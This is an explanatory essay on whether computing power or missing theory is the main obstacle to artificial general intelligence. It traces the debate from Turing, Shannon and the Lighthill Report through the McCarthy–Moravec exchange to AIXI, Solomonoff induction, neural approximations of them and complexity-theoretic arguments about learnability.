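# Whether Computation or Theory Is the Main Bottleneck to Artificial General Intelligence

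## What does it mean to say that computation, or theory, holds AGI back?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human. Researchers have argued since the first electronic computers about what keeps machines from reaching that level. Some say the obstacle is computation. In their view, the principles of intelligence are already available, or simple enough that people will find them by testing candidates, but machines have been too weak. Others say the obstacle is theory, because nobody yet understands some part of how intelligence works, and more computing power will not provide that understanding. The two answers lead to different forecasts, since analysts can extrapolate the supply of computing power from prices and investment but have no comparable way to predict when a discovery will happen.

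Researchers disagree about how to define AGI, and the definition chosen can affect whether computation or theory appears to be the main bottleneck. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines it as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that people take and converts the results into a score from 0% to 100%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans altogether, arguing that people differ too much and that there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources.

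The working definition above sets no limit on computation, and this omission matters most here. A system that uses far more computation than a brain still counts as AGI, provided somebody can afford to run it. Extra hardware can bring a system much closer to AGI if it may use any amount of computation on a task, but may help much less if the system must learn new tasks as fast as a person does.

Researchers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

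### The bottleneck as a counterfactual

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would bring AGI forward the most, with the other inputs fixed. Let T(C, I) be the date at which AGI arrives, given an amount of computation C and a stock of ideas I. Computation is then the bottleneck if

T(C, I) − T(10C, I) > T(C, I) − T(C, 10I),

that is, if ten times the computation would save more years than ten times the insight.

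In a discussion on the history of AI that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts online, one contributor imagines confiscating the computers of 99% of AI research sites and giving them to the remaining 1%. Each remaining site would have had a hundred times the computing power, which the contributor estimates would have been about a seven-year advantage. But this is seven years of hardware growth, and it would have meant seven years of AI progress only if hardware was what the sites lacked. The contributor also guesses that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%, which illustrates that other inputs seldom stay fixed when computation changes.

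Insight has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure algorithmic progress instead, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computation. An idea that cuts the computation needed for a result to a tenth is worth a tenfold increase in hardware. Multiplying physical computation by all such gains gives "effective compute". This measure works well for ideas that reduce the computation needed for something already possible. It fails for an idea without which no feasible amount of computation would reach the result, because the value of such an idea can't be expressed as a finite number of FLOP. Much of the case for theory rests on the claim that at least one such idea is still missing.

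### Running, training and searching

"Computation" covers three separate costs:

- the cost of running a finished system, in FLOP/s
- the cost of training it, which is the total FLOP needed to turn an untrained design into a competent one
- the cost of design search, which means trying out architectures, learning rules or theories of cognition until one of them yields general intelligence

Searching for a design that works also involves training. If it takes L FLOP to find out whether one candidate works, and a laboratory has to go through N candidates, the search takes roughly N × L FLOP. Small-scale tests lower L, and good ideas about where to look lower N, so theory directly affects how much computation the search needs. One person can therefore say that hardware was ample decades ago, and another that it is far from sufficient today, and both can be right if the first means the computation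 needed to run an AGI and the second means the computation needed to find one.

Alan Turing's early statement of the theory side shows how easily the main difficulty can shift between running a program and writing it. Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considers what it would take to build a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and concludes that "the problem is mainly one of programming". He thought machines were probably already fast enough to run such a program, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Writing it looked much harder, because at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years, even if they threw nothing away.

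Turing's solution was to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. The first machine would probably learn badly, so the experimenter would alter it, teach it again and keep the better version. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can choose the next change instead of waiting for a random one. In effect, he replaced the programming problem with the problems of training a machine and searching for a good design. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as teaching a human child, and he did not estimate how much computation the search would use.

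### Three things called theory, and the example of chess

"Theory" is just as loose a word. It can mean a specification, which states exactly what would solve the problem given unlimited computation. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, is an example. "Theory" can also mean an efficient algorithm, which solves the problem on a machine somebody can build, or an explanation of why the algorithm works and where it will fail. A field can have any one of these without the other two.

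A specification for perfect chess play has existed since before there were chess programs. Shannon (1950) wrote it down in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Starting from the current position, a machine would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. The rules guarantee that each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The machine would then work backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best continuation, to find the best first move.

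Shannon then estimated the computation required. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives (10^3)^40, or 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, choosing the first move would take more than 10^90 years, though the division gives about 10^106. A dictionary that stored the right move for every position would need around 10^43 entries.

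In 1950, then, chess had a complete theory in one sense and none in another. Shannon's comparison with Nim shows why it was hard to tell in advance whether chess lacked computation or ideas. In Nim, players take matches from piles. Write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. This rule makes search unnecessary, and engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. Shannon doubted that chess would ever have such a formula, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated. But he had no proof, and nobody could have told from the 10^120 figure alone whether chess was like Nim in this respect.

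Shannon proposed two practical designs in place of perfect play. A "type A" program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula (nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on, with small adjustments for mobility and weak pawns). Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about 10^9 positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond. A "type B" program follows only the forceful lines and scores a position only when it is quiet. To support this selective approach, Shannon cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all before choosing a move.

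### Explosion, raw power and missing ideas

Each extra move of depth multiplies the type A program's work by a thousand, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only one move further. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it became the main criticism in the best-known attack on early AI, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The report contains a survey of the field by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked for an outsider's view, and comments from other scientists. Lighthill argued that a general cause of twenty-five years of disappointment was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the explosion. He reported that in automated theorem proving it had rapidly cancelled any advantage from more computer power, and that the programs that worked were those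 into which people had put a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem.

Lighthill's complaint belongs under theory, in the second sense above, even though his obstacle is a shortage of computation. If the computation required grows exponentially, no realistic amount of hardware can make up the shortage, and the missing piece is an efficient algorithm.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, answered in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. His own complaint was that the field lacked theory in the sense of explanation. Too many of his colleagues programmed a computer to do something new and then published the fact that it had done it, often with no coherent account of how the program worked.

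He also predicted that master-level chess would take more than improvements to the existing methods of tree search, and that programs would have to recognise and use the patterns that players call chess ideas. By his own later account, this prediction was wrong. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that programs had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and that beating a world champion by brute force takes about 200 million positions per second. By comparison, de Groot's master had examined 44 positions in total to choose a move.

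McCarthy argued that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. That may well be true of chess, but his argument cannot show whether computation or theory is the bottleneck, because by that reasoning every success achieved with more hardware is further evidence of missing theory. Computation did a great deal to help computers reach grandmaster level sooner, and they reached it without the understanding McCarthy wanted.

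Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had made the opposite case three decades earlier. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued that AI was progressing slowly because computers were about a million times too weak. He based this figure on vision, estimating that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations per second, each across an image of a million pixels. A PDP-10, the standard research computer of the day, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He reduced this ratio to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

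Moravec also made a second argument, about the computation needed to search for a design, which did not depend on this arithmetic. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. The early aeroplanes lacked power for their weight, and the finer points of aerodynamics were easier to work out once something was in the air. As he put it, "With enough power anything will fly." Likewise, he thought, faster computers would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and the results would suggest improvements. He mocked colleagues who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with the laws of intelligence discovered before the machines were built.

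McCarthy replied within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he rejected the essay's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, calling it "simply false". He thought the field did not even have specifications for most problems, whereas Moravec thought it had the specifications and lacked the machines. McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he believed existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough.

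McCarthy's best argument was arithmetic. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time. If vision lacked only speed, Moravec could demonstrate it in slow motion. This is a strong reply to any claim that a system works and just needs more computing power to run at full speed. It is a much weaker reply to the claim that researchers need computing power to search for the right method, since a researcher who waits two days for each picture will not test many rival schemes. McCarthy seems to have recognized this, for he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase. One can hold both that a machine is fast enough in principle and that a faster one would get the field to AI sooner, but only the second claim is about a bottleneck.

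In 2007 McCarthy still said that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". No one has written a program that would prove him right, but that does not show he was wrong. His claim is more believable for some abilities than for others. *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay on the same dispute, accepts that for reasoning the hardware might plausibly be sufficient and the concepts missing, but calls this diagnosis "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy was similarly hesitant about vision in 1976, when he thought the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence but only "perhaps" human-level vision.

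### The two positions today

The present case for computation keeps the second strand of Moravec's argument but doesn't need his arithmetic. General learning methods already exist, and Richard Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that in the long run they have beaten hand-built knowledge as computation grew. On this view, if further ideas are needed, researchers will find them by testing many candidates at a scale large enough to show which ones work. More computation therefore helps researchers run systems, train them and search for new ideas, and without enough of it they cannot confirm that a good idea works.

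People who think theory is the main bottleneck can accept nearly all of that as history. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, grants that until about 2019 AI systems were too small for many algorithmic ideas to work at all. It argues that the field has since passed that threshold, and that the main constraint is now researchers' time to think up, design, implement and run experiments. One commenter replied that the constraint would be hardware, "as it has always been". Running experiments takes machines as well as people, so the constraint the post describes is partly computational, and its position is a fairly mild form of the theory view.

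A harder form starts from the uneven abilities of existing systems. *A Definition of AGI* found that the AI of 2025 was far ahead of educated adults on some specific tasks but lacked many of the core abilities that the paper's tests measure. A low score alone cannot show whether the missing ability needs a new method or only a larger system. People who see theory as the bottleneck expect that it needs a new method. They argue that a person can learn a new skill from a few examples and keep it, and that no one has an affordable algorithm that does the same across the whole range of cognitive work. If they are right, ten times the computation would make systems better at what they already do but bring AGI hardly any sooner.

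## Is there already a theory of general intelligence that lacks only computing power?

To find out whether a problem lacks theory or computing power, we can imagine having unlimited computing power and ask which program to run. For chess, the answer is Shannon's exhaustive search. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that other tasks, such as predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting a nephew, still look difficult even with infinite computing power. If nobody could name a program for such tasks, the obstacle would be a lack of theory, and faster machines would not help.

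AIXI is the best-known attempt to specify such a program for general intelligence. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 by combining a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with a rule for choosing actions. If AIXI does specify general intelligence, McCarthy's complaint that AI lacked specifications no longer holds, and the remaining task is to compute AIXI or something close to it.

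### A vote among programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The sequence can encode anything, including text, video or sensor readings. Every possible computer program counts as a hypothesis about where the data came from, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference machine U, a computer that can run any program. Programs are strings of bits.
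2. Keep every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and discard the rest.
3. Give each remaining program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, and separately of those that print 1 next. Each total, divided by the sum of the two, is the probability of that symbol.

Each program of n bits has a weight of 2^(−n), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, then M(x) is also the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x. The probability that 0 follows x is M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). Short programs get more weight, which makes this rule a precise form of Occam's razor.

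Suppose the data so far are 010101, and that on the chosen machine a 5-bit program prints 01 forever, while a 9-bit program prints 010101 and then breaks the pattern with a 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1. If these were the only programs left, the next symbol would be 0 with probability 16/17, about 94%. If it turned out to be 1, the 5-bit program would be eliminated and the 9-bit program would have all the weight. Many other programs also fit the data, but it would take sixteen pattern-breaking 9-bit programs to match the weight of the 5-bit one.

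This procedure learns fast. If a program of N bits generates the data, and the predictor always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it, it makes at most N mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight, because that weight was on the wrong symbol. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 2^(−N), because the true program is never eliminated. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that generates an endless film. If the shortest version of that program were a million bits long, the predictor would get at most about a million bits of the film wrong.

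A similar guarantee covers sources that involve randomness. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most K × ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source (its Kolmogorov complexity).

The second step makes M(x) impossible for any computer to calculate exactly. To find out which programs reproduce the data, one has to run them all, but some run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify those in advance. A computer can only run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that reproduces the data. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is.

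### From prediction to action

AIXI uses the same vote to choose actions. At each step t it outputs an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are now programs that take actions as input and print percepts. If its lifetime ends at step m, its next action is

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × Σ_{p: U(p, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−|p|).

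The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's, a weighted sum over all programs that would produce the percepts e_1 to e_m in response to the actions a_1 to a_m. The bracket before it adds up the rewards from now until the end. Each remaining Σ sums over the percepts that might come back, each max picks the best action after each of them, and argmax gives the action to take now. Shannon's ideal chess player also works backwards from the end of the game, but AIXI replaces the opponent who always finds the best reply with a weighted set of programs.

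For example, say an agent using the formula has two buttons and m steps left, and only two programs fit its history. Under both programs, the left button gives a reward of 0.2 per press. The right button gives 0 under the 5-bit program and 1 under the 9-bit program. Always pressing left yields a total of 0.2m. Pressing right once, then keeping whichever button proves better, yields (16/17) × 0.2(m − 1) + (1/17) × m on average. The second plan is better whenever m is greater than 4, so an agent with more than four steps left tries the right button without needing a separate rule for exploration.

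In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter claimed that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment, and gave auctions, poker and car driving as examples. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, makes the narrower claim that AIXI earns the highest average reward across all computable environments when simpler ones are given more weight under the 2^(−length) rule. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter had earlier defined machine intelligence as this average, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

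### Does the formula specify intelligence?

An optimum of this kind depends on the weights, which depend on the reference machine in the first step, since a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program. Switching machines therefore adds a constant to the length of every program and to the limit on mistakes. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the limit rises by 1,000.

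*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI has no such protection by constructing reference machines on which it fails badly. On one of these machines, every program begins with m random bits, and each bit decides whether the agent's two possible actions are swapped at the corresponding step. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so AIXI's actions make no difference to what it expects. Every policy is therefore "optimal" for an agent that lives m steps.

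Their other construction is more troubling. The two-button example can illustrate it if the 5-bit program is changed so that pressing the right button permanently ends all reward. Trying the right button then earns m/17 on average, against 0.2m for staying with the left, so AIXI never tries it, however long it runs. If the 9-bit program is the true one, AIXI loses 0.8 of reward at every step and never receives the evidence that would correct its mistake. On a machine where the two program lengths were reversed, AIXI would press the right button immediately.

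Leike and Hutter proved the general version, which is that for any computable policy, some reference machine makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero. Depending on which machine sets the weights in the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also considered a weaker kind of optimality, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy meets this requirement in the class of all computable environments, so it does not set AIXI apart. They concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

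The prediction guarantee does not carry over to agents because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. One can reply that the bad machines are contrived, and the researchers who constructed them call the first one unnatural. They also mention repairs, such as adding a drive to explore. But ruling out contrived machines requires a mathematical definition of "contrived", and so far nobody has found a natural one. The formula does not specify an agent's starting assumptions (its inductive bias), and unlimited computation does not supply them.

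Another objection is that AIXI is not part of the world it models. Its formula includes actions and percepts, but no computer, power supply or body that the world could damage. Because AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, it can't represent itself as part of its environment. One consequence, which critics call the anvil problem, is that a direct approximation of AIXI would have no reason not to drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to a related failure. An environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable even in the weak sense that AIXI's hypotheses require, so none of those hypotheses is true. AIXI's guarantees assume that one of them is, so they don't hold in a world with other minds like its own, which is the kind of world people always live in.

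Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, answered these and other objections in 2025. His original title promised rebuttals of nearly all criticisms, but he later withdrew it as "a drastic overstatement" and now holds that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. He thinks the negative result about reference machines is natural, because the choice of machine encodes some knowledge, as every prior does, and an agent that avoids a step it judges too dangerous is behaving sensibly. He adds that people can correct AIXI's mistakes by giving it a suitable history of interactions instead of leaving it to explore alone.

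Wyeth concedes that the criticism about embeddedness is true, but expects that some "embarrassingly small" modification will overcome it or at least patch it. He notes that people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind was separate from matter, and that many researchers expect AGI from language models although the standard training of these models does not address embeddedness. These analogies make it more believable that an agent can be very capable without a correct theory of its own place in the world, but they don't prove that the patch exists. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* already supplies an extension in which the agent's hypotheses allow for other universal agents, which gives some support to Wyeth's optimism.

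AIXI is a specification with known faults. Researchers disagree about how fundamental these faults are, but none expect faster hardware to remove them.

### What happens when computation is limited

Even a faultless ideal would need some way to be implemented on a machine. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is at least "limit computable". A quantity is limit computable if some ordinary program can keep printing guesses that eventually settle on the right value, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

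AIXI fails this test for two reasons. First, the estimated values of two actions may keep getting closer as the computation goes on. The actions may be exactly equal in value, or one may be better by an amount too small to have shown up yet, and no finite calculation can determine which. Second, for an agent with no fixed end to its life, the original definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever.

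Leike and Hutter solve both problems by redefining value so that it works step by step, and by accepting an action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting ε-optimal agent is limit computable. A real machine with unlimited time could therefore get as close to AIXI as anyone likes, but no one could know in advance how long that would take or tell when it had happened.

AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It acts at least as intelligently, in Hutter's sense, as any other agent within those limits. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l operations, because AIXItl runs about 2^l programs for up to t steps each.

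For l = 1,000, 2^l is about 10^301. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, which is very short for a program that has to drive a car or look after a child. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed about 4 × 10^35 operations. Even at l = 100, with t set to a single step, one decision would take that computer 40,000 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the requirement as "an unphysically large finite computer".

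Growth in hardware doesn't make AIXItl practical. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Because of the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described, tenfold growth would let AIXItl lengthen its programs by only 3.3 bits a year. At that rate, going from 100 bits to 1,000 would take about 270 years, and the agent would still be limited to programs of 125 characters.

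AIXI has to be simplified before it can run on a real computer. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built Monte Carlo AIXI, which replaced the set of all programs with context trees, simple models that predict the next bit from the last few bits. It also sampled possible futures at random instead of examining every one. Without being given the rules, the agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game, and a simplified Pac-Man in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. This was an achievement for one general program, but as Grau-Moya and colleagues note, the context-tree method is universal only for sources that depend on a limited stretch of the recent past. The designers made the agent practical to run by narrowing what it could learn, and choosing how to narrow it took ideas rather than more hardware.

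Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and then prints the opposite of its guess. The predictor is wrong at every step, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be roughly n bits long. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is uncomputable. It can be so short partly because it assumes unlimited computation, and no computable method can be both as short and as general.

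Legg's proof also implies that, although very powerful predictors exist, mathematicians working from a fixed set of axioms could never prove that a particular program is one. Proving that a predictor has power n would also prove that its complexity is about n, and for large enough n, the axioms can't prove that about any particular program.

The theorem is weaker evidence against a simple principle of intelligence than it appears, for two reasons. First, a predictor's complexity can come from data, since a short learning program that has processed a library of text becomes a predictor containing billions of bits. Second, the sequences that defeat a predictor are built by running it and contradicting its predictions, and most of the world does not produce data that way.

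Abram Demski, who researches the foundations of agency, has a different worry about starting from unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction has no uncertainty about logic or arithmetic, because it has infinite time to work everything out. A real reasoner often has to bet on the result of a calculation before finishing it, so a bounded mind may need some things that have no counterpart in the ideal. Wyeth thinks Demski is probably right, but still values AIXI as the limit that bounded systems approach. Wyeth also doubts that the particular way a system copes with limited computation will matter much for understanding early superintelligence.

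### Learning the vote instead of counting it

The exponential search time applies to a search that begins with no knowledge. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) quantifies how much knowledge speeds up the search. In a universal search guided by a predictive model, the time to find a solution is proportional to 2^b, where b is the number of bits the model needs to describe that solution. A model that shortens the description by d bits makes the search 2^d times faster, so saving 30 bits helps about as much as a billionfold increase in hardware. Learning can shorten the description by at most the amount of information that past data and the new solution share.

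Learned models could thus make an infeasible search feasible, and since 2024 researchers have tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor directly. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote random programs for a tiny universal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. The training runs used 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Networks were scored by log loss, which is higher the less probability a network gave to the symbol that came next. The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss weighs every program by how often it occurs in the training mix and how well it fits the data so far. Random programs occur with frequency 2^(−length), so a perfect learner would learn to weigh programs as Solomonoff's predictor does.

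The results were encouraging but far from perfect. Larger networks predicted better with every architecture tried. The large transformer, a network of the type used in today's language models, matched the best possible predictor on data from random context trees, where that predictor can be computed. Transformers trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But they failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, and errors grew with the length of the program that generated the data. According to the paper, there is no guarantee that the networks reproduce the universality of Solomonoff induction.

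They also observe that a random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but nobody will ever draw such a program. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training data are already weighted towards the patterns people care about. In effect, human writing substitutes for a well-chosen reference machine, which the specification leaves blank.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to ordinary pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. They argue that low log loss means good compression, and that good compression means approximating the weighted vote over the processes that produced the text. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the training objective contains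 no 2^(−length) weighting and no list of programs. The best predictor for a body of text matches the distribution of that text. A network may still learn algorithms and something like universal prediction, but the objective alone does not imply that it will. This objection seems logically right, but what large networks in fact learn is a question for experiments.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the guarantee still holds for a network that comes very close to the ideal. If η is the network's remaining gap in log loss, in bits, then the extra prediction error is at most a constant times η when averaged over environments weighted as they were in training. In a single environment of complexity K, though, the extra error can be as large as about η × 2^K.

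Their proof relies on a failure that occurs only after a rare opening. If a string of symbols begins one training sequence in a billion, spoiling the network's next million predictions after it raises the average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, which no benchmark would detect. But in an environment that always starts with that string, the network's predictions are no better than coin flips for a million steps. To rule out this kind of failure for every environment with 30 bits of complexity, training would have to reduce the gap in loss to roughly a billionth of a bit, and each further bit of complexity halves the permitted gap.

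This is a worst case. Li and Teng prove that such a predictor can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. A network that has learned a general rule will often apply it after openings it has never seen. Li and Teng also show that if no environment becomes more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error grows only in proportion to log C + Cη. Developers can therefore limit the error on an important but rare kind of task by adding examples of it to the training data. This works only for tasks they can name in advance, and a general intelligence would also have to handle tasks they didn't anticipate.

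One experiment separates a shortage of hardware from a shortage of method. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions, in the spirit of Solomonoff's weights. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well. Standard optimisers, starting from random settings, failed to find this solution, even though the network could represent it. Because the experiment used a single small task, it can't show that larger networks or longer runs would also fail.

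### Is an efficient approximation a matter of hardware or of theory?

For methods that list programs and run them, theory is the bottleneck. Ten times the computation lets AIXItl search programs 3.3 bits longer, so an idea that removed 30 bits from the search would help more than nine years of hardware growth could. Genewein and colleagues agree that giving more computation to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems. They credit breakthroughs to better priors, heuristics and shortcuts that make search more efficient.

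Trained networks are a harder case, because they acquire such shortcuts from data and computation together. A supporter of the computation view can argue that the efficient approximation already exists. On this view, gradient descent on log loss is the algorithm, human text supplies the bias, AIXI's formula suggests adding search and planning, and the remaining step is to scale up. Genewein and colleagues find some support for this in the theory and see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking the present approach a long way. But they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

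They themselves compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They add that universal AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI. Most of what made neural networks work came from outside that theory, so their success is weak evidence that formulating the ideal was the hard part and that the rest needed only better hardware.

Under the definitions used so far, an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction or AIXI would count as theory because it is an algorithm, whether a person or a machine finds it. Gradient descent may already be that algorithm, in which case only computation and data are lacking. If it is, larger training runs should keep reducing error in unfamiliar environments as well as common ones, and the computation required should not double with every bit of complexity. Some theorists claim to have proved that no learner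 could achieve this for human-level ability. Solomonoff induction and AIXI can't settle the matter because their definitions assume unlimited computation.

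## Has human-level intelligence been proved too hard to learn from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no method, existing or future, can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. If they are right, neither training larger networks on human data nor finding a better way to learn from that data will produce AGI. Their argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

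### Hard problems and easy instances

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's size n. If the number of steps is n^2, an instance of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If the number is 2^n, the same instance takes about 10^30 steps, and an instance of size 101 takes twice as many.

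Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability (SAT). A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true", and the solver has to find out whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. A hundred variables allow about 10^30 assignments, but checking any one is quick. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly make up the class NP. SAT and many other problems are NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

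NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for SAT is slow or wrong on some puzzles, but it may still take only seconds to solve the ones people care about. For instance, a fast algorithm solves every puzzle in which each condition mentions at most two variables. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises the same issue for mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard across the infinitely many possible instances, but this would matter little if the theorems mathematicians want to prove are much easier than the worst case.

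### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of bits. Ingenia can sample these pairs from a distribution D. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that behaves roughly as people do.

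They set a very low standard for "roughly". Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation s. A random guess is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of a situation in bits. The learning method may also fail most of the time, provided it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 1, for example, both could be 1%. If guessing succeeds 1% of the time, it would then be enough for one training run in a hundred to produce a program that succeeds 2% of the time.

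Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method. The researchers also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for engineers who train on text scraped from the internet.

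Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one, and knows that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time
- no program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin over a coin flip in the second case is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to distinguish the case where a perfect program exists from the case where no useful program exists, even though the task looks easy.

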